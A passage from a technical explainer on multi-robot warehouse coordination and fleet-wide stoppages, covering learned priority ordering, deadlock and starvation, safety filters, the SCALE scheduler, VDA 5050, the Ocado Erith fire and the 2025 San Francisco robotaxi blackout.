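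A second part of the network builds the order from these summaries, one place at a time. It assigns each robot a probability of going first and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. It then removes that robot from the list, recalculates the probabilities and draws the second. Because the draws are random, repeated runs give different orders. In the main tests, the planner used five orders per round and kept the one that scored best.

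Sometimes even the best-scoring order leaves a robot without a path. The software then gives that robot its shortest path regardless of the others, and a repair routine goes through the whole plan step by step. It takes the robots in random order and inserts waits wherever two would collide. The researchers call this "purely a safety repair", because it prevents collisions without ensuring that any robot makes progress. On the Symbotic-style floor, the chosen order needed repair in 34 per cent of rounds with 80 robots and in 97 per cent with 120. In the densest traffic, preventing collisions therefore depended on a hand-written routine in almost every round, and that routine could make a high-ranked robot wait for a low-ranked one.

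### What the simulations found

The researchers simulated two floors. One resembles an Amazon fulfilment centre, with parallel aisles and obstacles covering about 15 per cent of the map. The other is laid out like a Symbotic warehouse, with narrow cross-aisles and obstacles covering 57 per cent. Each planner had one second of processor time per round. The table gives the average number of tasks each robot finished in 800 steps.

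| Planner | Amazon-style, 80 robots | Amazon-style, 120 robots | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | Symbotic-style, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned orders (RL-RH-PP) | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Random orders (RH-PP) | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| Longest journey first | 27.2 | 17.7 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| WPPL | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Priority-Based Search | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| PIBT | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

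WPPL, which won a 2023 competition in robot coordination, makes a quick plan and uses the remaining time to improve parts of it. PIBT plans only one step ahead. Conflict-Based Search looks for optimal plans, but in tests of all three methods it ran out of time and finished fewer than five tasks per robot in every setting.

The gain over random orders averaged 25 per cent but varied widely. It was 3 per cent with 80 robots on the Amazon-style floor and five orders per round, and 80 per cent with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style floor and one order per round. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes the 25 per cent as a gain over traditional algorithms as well as random search, which is broader than the results support. The learned method beat WPPL by 7 to 13 per cent, but Priority-Based Search beat the learned method by 13 per cent with 80 robots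 on the Symbotic-style floor.

A warehouse operator can also choose how many robots to run. With each method at its own best fleet size and planning horizon, the learned method completed 1,740 tasks on the Symbotic-style floor with 100 robots, and Priority-Based Search completed 1,666 with 80. The learned method therefore completed 4 per cent more tasks but used 25 per cent more robots. On the Amazon-style floor, it beat random orders by 6 per cent with the same number of robots. These smaller leads are probably the better guide to what an operator would gain. Gains of this size could still be worthwhile. Han Zheng, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that 2 or 3 per cent more throughput matters a great deal in a very large warehouse.

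The researchers tested a network trained on the Symbotic-style floor, without retraining, on four unfamiliar versions of that floor: one with shorter aisles, one with longer aisles, one with the inbound and outbound docks swapped, and one with the docks alternating along the edge. The learned orders beat both random orders and Priority-Based Search on all four, with the largest gains where the change made congestion worse. All the versions had the same outer dimensions. The network ties what it learns to absolute positions on the map, so it can't transfer directly to a building of another size.

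The researchers also examined which robots the network ranks highest. They paused one simulation with 100 robots at planning rounds 0, 30 and 100, drew 100 priority orders each time and mapped every robot's average rank. Random orders gave all robots middling average ranks. The learned orders gave high ranks to robots inside congested areas, even though a robot deep in a jam can hardly move. This works because the robots at the edge then have to plan around the robots inside. Many of those at the edge backed away from their own goals, which opened the aisle for the robots behind them.

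In another run, the software used random rankings for the first 30 rounds, until a jam had formed, and then switched to learned rankings. Throughput began to recover about 15 rounds later. This is good evidence that the learned ranking itself cleared the jam, although it comes from a single simulated warehouse.

All of these results come from simulation. MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment", and Symbotic, which employs two of the five authors, funded the research. The simulated robots all move in step and can go in any of four directions without turning, whereas real warehouse robots often have to rotate on the spot first. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) points out that rotation makes it even more likely that a low-ranked robot will find no path. Computing time seems to be less of an obstacle. Proposing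 an order took 32 milliseconds and testing it took 46, so a system that replans every five seconds could try dozens of orders for about 100 robots.

### DeepFleet: forecasting who will wait

Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* models forecast congestion without choosing an order themselves. The four designs differ in how they represent the floor and its robots.

The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its own recent movements and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. The robot-floor model also predicts actions one robot at a time, but each prediction can use information from the whole floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture, with each location as a pixel, and predicts the next picture. The graph-floor model treats locations as points in a network and passes information along the connections between them.

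For each 60-second forecast, a model started from a real situation on one of the seven test floors and predicted a short way ahead. The software then fed that prediction back in as the new starting point, and so on to the end of the minute. The test data covered seven days. One measure was the distance in metres between predicted and actual paths, after allowing for differences in timing. Another was the congestion delay error, which starts from the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

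share lost = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) / actual travel time

The error is the relative difference between the predicted and the true share.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 | about 5 million | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 | about 700,000 | 16.1 | 9.6% |
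| Graph-floor | 13 | about 2 million | 10.8 | 14.2% |
| Image-floor | 900 | about 3 million | 25.0 | 186.6% |

If robots really lose 20 per cent of their time to congestion, a 3.4 per cent error would put the forecast at 19.3 or 20.7 per cent, and a 187 per cent overestimate would put it at 57 per cent. The image-floor model's forecasts included robots that jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The two designs built on local interactions did well for their size, but the models also differed in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

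Congestion error measures the traffic as a whole, so a model could have a low error and still predict delays for the wrong robots. The best model's predicted paths were off by nearly nine metres on average.

The models learned from traffic that Amazon's existing software had produced. If the orchestrator uses their forecasts to rank or route robots differently, the traffic will change, and the training data may contain little like it. The forecasts and the new controller would therefore need to be tested together, but the paper tests only the forecasting.

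Amazon's claim of a 10 per cent gain, by contrast, is about control. Francis, in *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot* (1 July 2025), reported it as an expected improvement, and Amazon gave no baseline, test period or number of sites. The figure is plausible. If robots lose 20 per cent of their travel time to congestion, halving that loss would cut total travel time by 10 per cent. But the published accuracy results don't support the claim, because a model can perfectly predict a jam that no one can prevent. A switchback test like Lyft's, with the new control turned on and off at the same sites, would provide direct evidence.

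### Starvation under a throughput reward

Starvation can affect robots and warehouse tasks as well as passengers. Unlike deadlock, it leaves the rest of the fleet working, so the overall figures may look good.

Suppose a robot has one ten-minute task waiting, and a new two-minute task arrives every two minutes. In an hour, it can finish either 30 short tasks or the long task and 25 short ones, for a total of 26. A program rewarded for the number of tasks finished learns to skip the long task. Because the reward doesn't depend on how long anyone has waited, the program makes the same choice an hour later.

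RL-RH-PP's reward has a milder form of this weakness. In a fleet of 100, a stalled robot lowers the reward by 10 in each round, whether it has been stuck for one round or for fifty. Apart from discounting, fifty rounds of stalling lower the reward by the same amount whether they all fall on one robot or are spread across fifty. A robot that shuffles back and forth avoids the stalling penalty and affects the reward only through its distance from its goals. The researchers report averages for the fleet, which can't show whether any one robot fared much worse than the others.

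*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) reports how many tasks each machine finished under a planner with no priority order. A single network scores every location on the map, and all the machines use these scores to choose their moves. The only reward is the number of goals the whole fleet completes. Choe tested the planner with 10,000 simulated machines. On the warehouse map, every machine finished at least six tasks, and most of the variation in task counts came from the length of the journeys the machines happened to get.

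On maps of city streets, the average machine finished about eight tasks in 2,500 steps, but about 63 machines in Berlin (0.63 per cent of the fleet) and 34 in Paris (0.34 per cent) finished none. The planner had higher throughput on both maps than any other method Choe tested. Most of the machines that finished nothing kept moving throughout. Half of those in Berlin never stood still for more than 32 steps in a row, so an alarm for stationary vehicles would have missed many of them.

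They would not have been visible in the total either. Had all 63 worked at the average rate, the Berlin fleet's throughput would have risen by less than 1 per cent, while Choe's three training runs differed from one another by nearly 5 per cent. He suspects the cause is unresolved congestion in particular places, and notes that the reward has no term for fairness. He didn't train a version with a different reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped.

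The usual remedy is ageing, a rule that raises a task's priority the longer it waits. In the example above, suppose each task's score is one divided by its duration in minutes, which gives 0.5 for a short task and 0.1 for the long one. If the rule adds 0.01 for every minute of waiting, the long task overtakes newly arrived short ones after about 40 minutes. If it adds 0.04, the long task overtakes them after about ten minutes. Ageing spreads delay across tasks but doesn't add capacity. While the robot is busy with the long task, five short ones queue up, and later ones each wait about ten minutes until a gap in arrivals lets the robot catch up.

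Ranking by deadline has a similar effect, since an order becomes more urgent as its lorry's departure approaches, but it does nothing for tasks without a deadline. The RL-RH-PP researchers suggest that a future version could choose tasks as well as priorities, with a reward that also counts lateness. Training with that reward would discourage long waits but wouldn't set a limit on them. A fixed rule outside the network could do so by moving any robot or task to the top of the ranking after a set time.

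### Priority inversion and priority inheritance

Even a top-ranked robot can end up waiting for robots ranked far below it. Suppose robot H is carrying an urgent case and needs to cross a junction where low-ranked robot L is standing. L can leave only through a cell that medium-ranked robot M also needs. M outranks L, so M takes the cell, and if more medium-ranked robots follow, L stays where it is and H keeps waiting. This is priority inversion, a problem first studied in computers, where a low-priority program can hold something that a high-priority one needs.

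Under priority inheritance, L takes on H's rank until it has moved out of the way, so M has to yield to L and the junction clears. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) credits the idea to 1990 work on computer scheduling by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

PIBT (Priority Inheritance with Backtracking), the one-step planner in the MIT and Symbotic comparison, builds on this rule. If H pushes L, and L has to push another robot, that robot also inherits H's rank, and so on down the chain. If the last robot has nowhere to go, the planner backtracks and the robot behind it tries a different move. *winPIBT* (2019), which extends the method to plan several steps ahead, describes how PIBT adds ageing, which raises a robot's priority at every step until it reaches its goal, then lowers it. According to *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025), the top robot therefore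 arrives within a bounded number of steps, and the next one can then do the same.

The guarantee requires every location on the floor plan to lie on a loop, according to *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024). The corridor with the side bay has no loops. If B ranks above A there, B pushes A back to cell 1, which is B's own destination, and A has no way out. Ageing doesn't help because both priorities grow at the same rate, so B still ranks above A. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) identifies this weakness at dead ends and proposes temporary priorities as a remedy.

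Turning also causes problems for PIBT, which assumes that a robot told to leave its cell will be gone by the next step. A robot that has to rotate first will still be there. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) therefore introduces a modified version of PIBT for robots that turn.

PIBT is also inefficient in heavy traffic. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) explains that the top robot takes its preferred move even if that delays all the others. On the Symbotic-style floor with 80 robots, PIBT finished 5.2 tasks per robot, compared with 18.4 for the learned orders. The RL-RH-PP paper attributes the gap to PIBT's lack of look-ahead, so it is a poor measure of how much ageing reduces throughput. An orchestrator could use learned orders for most robots and put any that had waited past a limit at the top. Nobody has tested that combination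 on RL-RH-PP, and it would have to avoid cases like the corridor, where moving B to the top would leave A without a path.

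## Avoiding collisions and keeping the fleet moving

RL-RH-PP's repair routine prevents collisions, but that alone is not enough to keep robots moving. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that a bad event, such as a collision, never happens, from liveness, which means that a good event, such as every robot reaching its destination, eventually happens.

### Four robots at a crossing

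Suppose two aisles cross, each with one lane in each direction, and robots keep to the right. The crossing has four cells, and a robot going straight drives through two of them. Four robots arrive at once, one from each side. Their only rule is to enter a cell if it is empty, so each drives into its first cell.

| Robot | Stands in | Needs next | Robot in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | south-east cell | north-east cell | Westbound |
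| Westbound | north-east cell | north-west cell | Southbound |
| Southbound | north-west cell | south-west cell | Eastbound |
| Eastbound | south-west cell | south-east cell | Northbound |

These robots will never collide, so the rule is safe. But they will never leave either, because each is waiting for the next one round the circle. This deadlock means the rule fails on liveness.

A recording can show a collision, but it can't prove that liveness has failed, because the robots might still move after it ends. Operators therefore need a time limit, such as 60 seconds to clear a crossing.

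Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes prevention, avoidance, and detection with recovery as ways to handle deadlocks. To prevent the deadlock above, the orchestrator could make each robot reserve both of its cells before entering. No robot would then hold one cell while waiting for another, but fewer robots could use the crossing at once. An avoidance rule would hold back the fourth robot only while the other three were in their first cells. With detection and recovery, the software lets the circle form and then orders one robot to back out, which works only if there is free space behind it.

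### Checked software around a learned planner

Engineers can't verify a large neural network by reading it, and tests cover only the situations someone thought to test. They can instead put a small program between the network and the robots, and verify that program.

One such program is a shield, which checks each proposed action against a model of what is allowed and replaces any forbidden action. If a learned planner directs the eastbound robot to enter the crossing when the other three are already there, the shield makes it wait instead. To build a shield, engineers work backwards from the states they want to exclude and mark every state that inevitably leads to one of them. The number of states grows quickly with the number of robots. Ten robots on a floor of 1,000 cells can stand in about 10³⁰ arrangements, so a shield for a large fleet usually has to deal with one small area at a time.

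In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally drives, and a simple, verified controller takes over while there is still time to avoid harm. For example, a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs up to 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot can travel another metre between checks, so the switch has to happen when an obstacle is 3 metres away. The backup controller also has to bring the vehicle to a state it can safely stay in. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot in a warehouse aisle, but a group of cars that stop together can block a road.

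A control barrier function limits movement gradually instead of switching. It is a number h that is positive while the robots are safely apart and zero at the limit. For two robots, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, use

h = d² − D²

where d is the distance between the robots and D is the safety margin. The software allows only commands that satisfy

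dh/dt ≥ −γh

so h can fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. The constant γ sets how abruptly the robots may close in on each other. If they drive straight towards each other and share the duty to slow down equally, neither may go faster than γh/(4d). The table gives the limits for a margin of 1 metre and a γ of 1 per second.

| Distance between robots (metres) | h | Speed limit for each robot (metres per second) |
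|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A filter on each robot takes the planner's command and finds the closest command within the limit. It needs only the planner's output, so it works with any planner, including a neural network.

### How separate filters produce deadlock

Now suppose the two robots and their destinations lie on one straight line, with each robot's destination behind the other robot. Both planners command their robots to go straight ahead. The closest permitted command is also straight ahead, only slower, so neither filter adds any sideways movement. The robots slow down as in the table and stop a metre apart, even if the floor on both sides is empty.

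Grover and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how far the destinations lie beyond each other, and even if one robot drives much more aggressively than the other. In their experiment with three small wheeled robots, all three stopped short of their destinations although nothing had malfunctioned, and a person had to free them. The robots were at the edge of the safe region, where any movement towards their destinations would have broken the margin, so the filters correctly returned a speed of zero.

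A small random push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues therefore designed a procedure that provably gets them out of deadlock without a central controller, and tested it with two and three robots. Larger fleets are harder to analyse because the number of possible deadlock arrangements grows combinatorially with the number of robots. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) also avoids central control, and adds an indicator of when the robots need to start resolving a deadlock.

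A central controller can decide which robot gives way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) describes one that collects every robot's position and speed and calculates all the accelerations together. It allows only one robot at a time into the conflict zone, whose size depends on the robots' stopping distances. A table called the yielding matrix contains two numbers for each pair of robots. The difference between them sets a preference for which robot holds back, but the controller can still let the robots cross in a different order.

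The paper derives conditions on the matrix and on the robots' ordinary controllers that rule out deadlock. The only tests were simulations of identical robots in straight corridors. The method also needed a larger safety margin, because a robot with limited braking power can't always satisfy the barrier condition exactly.

### SCALE and its precedence graph

*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, July 2026) presents SCALE, a system for mixed fleets of forklifts, robots with arms and robots that carry shelves. SCALE prevents deadlock through the way it releases movements. Its planner uses conventional search, with no learned part. The release software works from a finished plan, so it could in principle also work with a learned planner, if something first checked that the plan was valid.

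In each scheduling round, SCALE releases at most a fixed number of steps of each robot's path. The robots must be able to complete the released steps without colliding or getting stuck. The next round of planning starts where those steps end, so the software can still change the rest of each path.

Before it releases anything, SCALE checks the coming steps for circles of robots waiting on one another and groups the robots in each circle. It replans each group together and sends idle robots that are in the way to nearby free spots. The other robots plan alone, on routes that avoid busy stretches and oncoming traffic.

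A precedence graph sets the order of movements. Each point in the graph is one move by one robot, and an arrow from one move to another means the second may start only after the first has finished. Arrows link each robot's moves in sequence. They also link moves by different robots if the robots would sweep through overlapping areas. These areas take account of each robot's shape and turning circle, plus a margin of 15 to 30 centimetres.

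Suppose a forklift is due to cross a junction before a shelf robot. The forklift's moves are F1 (approach), F2 (cross) and F3 (drive away), and the same moves for the shelf robot are S1, S2 and S3. S2 overlaps with both F2 and F3, so arrows run from F2 and F3 to S2. The shelf robot can approach at any time but can't cross until the forklift has finished F3, so a late forklift causes a delay instead of a collision.

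Cao's lemma applies to a valid plan in which every move has a rank, with lower ranks going earlier. If each move starts only after all the moves with arrows to it have finished, the robots can neither collide nor deadlock. The proof has two parts:

- Collisions: if the areas of two moves don't overlap, the moves can't cause a collision. If they do overlap, an arrow connects them, so they never happen at the same time.
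- Deadlock: every arrow runs from an earlier move to a later one. A circle of arrows would require some move to come before itself, which is impossible. Among the unfinished moves, there is therefore always an earliest one that has nothing left to wait for.

At the four-robot crossing, the circle would appear in the planned moves before the software released them, and SCALE would replan all four robots' moves together.

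### What the lemma assumes

The proof depends on several conditions, some about the plan and others about the warehouse.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The planner has found a valid plan in which no two conflicting moves have the same rank | An arrow may point the wrong way and send a robot into a space that another has not left |
| Every move that starts also finishes | Robots behind a broken-down machine wait indefinitely |
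| Each robot and its load stay within the calculated area | Two robots can collide while obeying the graph |
| A robot reports a move as finished only when it is | The orchestrator may release the next robot too early |
| Nothing else is on the floor | A robot may hit a person or a fallen box that the graph doesn't contain |

The planner sometimes fails to find a plan in time. Cao recorded 10,000 local problems from a simulation, each with 2 to 20 robots, and the planner solved 90 per cent of them within half a second. When it fails, SCALE splits the group, shortens the part of the plan it will release, allows more time and tries again. The paper doesn't prove that this always succeeds, and its later theorem on the whole system covers only problems that the planner can solve. If no new release arrives, the robots stop at the end of the last one, which keeps them safe but doesn't get them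 to their destinations.

Lost messages are less dangerous than false ones. If a report that a move has finished gets lost, the orchestrator treats the move as unfinished and other robots wait longer than necessary. If a faulty sensor reports a move as finished before it is, the proof no longer guarantees that the next robot will avoid a collision.

A fixed order can also spread one robot's delay through the fleet. If someone blocks the forklift for two minutes, the shelf robot waits too, although the junction is empty. The full version of SCALE can therefore reverse the order of two robots at a junction, but only before either has started the affected moves. It chooses the reversals that minimise the predicted finishing times and rules out any that would create a circle. In simulations with lost messages and two-minute stoppages, this cut the average time to finish from 793 to 648 seconds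 for 50 robots and from 396 to 297 seconds for 20.

Liveness can also come from the way a warehouse stores its goods. Zhang, Geft and colleagues (2026), in *Complete, Scalable, and Robust Prioritized Planning for Multi-Robot Ordered Storage and Retrieval*, guarantee deadlock-free planning even when every storage cell is full. They arrange the loads so that robots can fetch each one in the planned departure order without moving the others. The arrangement can tolerate changes to that order up to a limit the designer chooses. Beyond that limit, one load may block another and the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers tested the method in simulation on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

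### SCALE in simulation and in a warehouse

Cao compared SCALE with two industrial methods in a three-day simulation of 300 robots. One, which reserves groups of neighbouring points, reached about 35 tasks a minute, but its throughput began to collapse after about 30 hours and was almost zero by hour 42. Its rules for giving way could not clear the deadlocks that had built up, and it finished less than 40 per cent of the tasks. This failure would not have appeared in a test lasting one working day. The other method kept running, with throughput about 30 per cent lower than SCALE's, but needed several interventions to resolve local conflicts.

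SCALE then ran for three days in a real warehouse, where 100 robots completed about 30,000 tasks. It scheduled movements every 10 seconds. Planning took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds per round, and the total stayed well below 10 seconds even with the added time to decide which movements to release.

This is good evidence that the software is fast enough for a site of that size, but weaker evidence for safety and liveness. Cao describes the operation as free of collisions and deadlocks, but the account of the deployment includes no counts of collisions, near misses, deadlocks or manual interventions. Even if all 30,000 tasks were completed without a collision, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as one in 10,000 tasks, or about one a day at this site. The deployment also had no comparison period with another system, so the claimed throughput gain of more than 30 per cent rests on the simulation.

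### Released paths and late reassignment

Many warehouses use robots from several manufacturers, so their fleet software needs a common format for orders. VDA 5050 is a voluntary interface standard from the German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, is the first to account for robots that choose their own paths between points.

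The VDA specification *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) divides an order into a base and a horizon. The base is the released part of the route, which the robot may drive. The horizon is the part that the orchestrator has planned but not yet released. If no further release arrives, the robot stops at the last point of the base.

| | Base (released) | Horizon (not released) |
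|---|---|---|
| May the robot drive it? | Yes | No |
| Can the orchestrator change it? | No | Yes, or delete it |
| What happens if the connection fails? | The robot drives on to the last released point | The robot doesn't enter it |

The base is fixed because wireless messages may arrive late or not at all. If the orchestrator shortened a route and gave the space to another robot, the first robot might never receive the change. The orchestrator must therefore treat the whole base as already driven.

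This limits how late the orchestrator can reassign a task. Suppose robot A is on its way to collect the case of tomatoes from the first section, and a closer robot becomes free. The orchestrator can immediately change where A goes after its last released point, but it can't take back the route up to that point.

The orchestrator can try to cancel the order, although the standard describes cancellation as unreliable too. A robot that receives the cancellation tries to stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may have to continue to the next suitable point. The robot must also finish any action that it can't interrupt, such as a lift. If a different order arrives before then, the robot rejects it and carries on with the old one. The orchestrator has to keep A's released route clear of other robots until A has confirmed that it has stopped.

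A shorter base makes reassignment easier but can interrupt traffic. The shelf robots in Cao's fleet have a top speed of 1.3 metres per second, so they can cover 13 metres between scheduling rounds. If the base is shorter than that, a robot at full speed would have to stop and wait for the next round. But a robot that has just lost its connection with a 13-metre base could drive all 13 metres after someone orders the fleet to stop. Urgent cases therefore need a separate stopping system, such as an emergency stop on the robot itself.

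The standard also has release zones, which a robot may enter only with the orchestrator's permission. The robot must request access before entering, even if its released route runs through the zone, and must stay out if no answer arrives in time. If the orchestrator withdraws permission while the robot is inside, the robot stops, continues or leaves, depending on how the operator configured the zone. The orchestrator must treat the permission as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal.

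VDA 5050 assigns the fleet software the task of detecting and resolving deadlocks, but it doesn't specify how, and it states that it is not a safety standard. An orchestrator can therefore comply with the specification and still let the four robots block the crossing.

### Learning to resolve deadlocks

Robots can also learn to get past one another without a central plan. Müller trained simulated robots in groups of four on small warehouse and factory floors. Each robot saw a five-by-five square of cells around itself and knew its own position and destination. It earned 0.5 points the first time it reached its destination and another point when all four robots were at theirs, and it lost a point for each collision. The robots trained without a shield to remove forbidden moves.

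Müller compared two training methods, PPO and IMPALA, with two conventional planners on 100 random sets of starting points and destinations per floor. The table gives the percentage of cases in which all four robots arrived.

| Floor | PPO | IMPALA | Conflict-Based Search | MA-A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with parallel blocks | 96 | 90 | 83 | 100 |
| The same warehouse with dead ends | 100 | 88 | 33 | 23 |
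| Warehouse with diagonal aisles | 94 | 98 | 80 | 44 |
| Factory | 97 | 93 | 77 | 34 |

The learned policies did far better where dead ends made deadlock likely. Conflict-Based Search generally produced faster plans when it succeeded, but it often found none within the one-minute limit. Both conventional planners are weak baselines for planning speed. Müller didn't include newer planners, such as the LaCAM* planner that Cao used, which find workable plans much faster.

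Results were worse with larger groups and on unfamiliar floors. On the block layout, the PPO policy trained with four robots worked well with up to eight, did worse above eight, and failed completely above 17. A PPO policy trained only on the factory floor succeeded in 34 per cent of cases across all four floors. Adding the diagonal layout to its training raised this to 58 per cent without any extra practice. Each of these policies came from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

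Müller also trained vehicles in a more realistic factory simulation with single-lane tracks. They lost a point for a collision and 0.01 points per second for each of two workstations that stood idle. The penalty for a collision therefore equaled that for leaving both stations idle for 50 seconds. In many training runs, the vehicles learned to stand still. Leaving both stations idle for 1,000 seconds loses 20 points, and many of the policies scored about −20. The best scored −16.9. A larger penalty for collisions would make standing still even more attractive, so a reward for this kind of task also has to make progress worthwhile.

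### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online supermarket Ocado uses robots on a grid to assemble grocery orders. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters, and took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. It received no reports of injuries. Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that the fire led to cancelled orders.

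Ocado attributed the fire to a collision between three robots. In its first statement, quoted in The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*, the company wrote that this "appears to have been" the cause. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) presented it as established, without new evidence. The fire brigade's page, last updated the day after the fire began, confirms the scale of the fire but doesn't mention robots and describes the cause as under investigation.

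Ocado first expected the site to return to normal within a week, which was too optimistic. On 26 July, some orders were leaving the building again, but the company was still working to restore normal service over the following weeks. The fire disrupted the wider operation even though, by Ocado's estimate, it damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid.

Neither statement explains why the robots collided. The planner may have given them conflicting routes, or a robot may have failed to brake, reported the wrong position or hit something that had fallen onto the grid. A proof like Cao's rules out only the conflicting routes, and only if the software implements it correctly. It also doesn't limit the damage after a collision. According to Ocado Group, fire protection measures, many of them dating from a 2019 safety review, contained the damage.

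The cause of the Erith collision is therefore unpublished, and the fire isn't evidence for or against learned planners. To find the cause, an investigator would need the routes the software released to the three robots, the positions the robots reported, and their brake and motor records.

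## When many machines stop at once

A driverless car usually stops when it can't handle a situation, but a stopped robotaxi can hold up buses, ambulances and private cars.

A minimal risk condition is the stopped or otherwise stable state that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, and covers both a car parked at the kerb and one halted in its lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum requirement that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the standard. At that level a person must be ready to take over, whereas a level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal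 risk condition by itself.

For a single car, the case for stopping is strong. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so one that has lost a sensor can do serious harm if it drives on. A stationary car can't run anyone over, though other drivers may hit it. Pulling over can also be more dangerous than staying put. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) mentions the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The car had stopped after the impact and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it.

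Even if stopping is safe for a single car, it is safe for a whole fleet only if the cars stop independently of one another, other traffic has room to pass, the cars get moving again quickly, and emergency services have a clear route.

### Independent stops and shared faults

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that disables many machines at once, such as a bad software update, a lost connection to a data centre or a power cut.

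Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles and each is stopped 1 per cent of the time. If the stops are independent, the average number stopped at any moment is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The standard deviation, which measures the usual distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most of the time, between 7 and 13 vehicles are stopped, and the chance of finding 30 or more is well below one in a million.

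If one shared fault causes all the stops, each vehicle is still stopped 1 per cent of the time and the average number stopped is still 10. But for 99 per cent of the time no vehicle is stopped, and for the other 1 per cent, nearly four days a year, all 1,000 are.

| Cause of the stops | Average number stopped | Usual number stopped | Share of time with all 1,000 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults (1% of the time) | 10 | 7 to 13 | effectively 0 |
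| One shared fault (1%) | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Independent faults (0.9%) and a shared fault (0.1%) | 10 | 6 to 12 | 0.1% |

The mixed case is probably the most realistic. On an ordinary day that fleet looks almost the same as one with only independent faults, but for nearly nine hours a year all of its vehicles stand still at once. An operator that published only the average time its cars spend stopped would report the same figure for all three fleets.

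The dependence between vehicles doesn't have to be strong to matter. If n is the number of vehicles, p the share of time each is stopped and ρ the correlation between the stops of any two, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With no correlation, this gives the 3 calculated above. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 10, because a fleet of 1,000 contains almost 500,000 pairs of vehicles and their small correlations add up. Robotaxis in one fleet are linked in many ways, since they usually run the same software and maps, depend on the same remote staff and drive in the same weather.

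### Room to pass, recovery and emergency routes

On a street with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane free, but two side by side close that direction. Suppose cars stop at random places across 500 blocks of such streets. Ten cars form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 500 chance of being in the same block, so on average 0.09 pairs share one. A hundred cars form 4,950 pairs, of which about 10 share a block. Ten times as many stopped cars therefore produce 110 times as many pairs that could block a street. Random placement is an optimistic assumption, since an orchestrator sends cars to where the passengers are.

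Recovery slows down as well. Ten crews that each need half an hour per car could clear ten stopped cars in half an hour, but 1,000 would take them 50 hours. The crews would also have to drive through the traffic jam to reach the cars.

An isolated breakdown will rarely get in the way of an ambulance. But a blackout, an earthquake or a very large crowd can stop many cars and increase the number of emergencies at the same time. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, emergency calls rose by 40 per cent, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's investigation of city records.

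### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The blackout began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E and cut power to nearly a third of the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, the car first sends a request to remote assistance workers, who give guidance without steering the car, and waits until one of them confirms that it may go.

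Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

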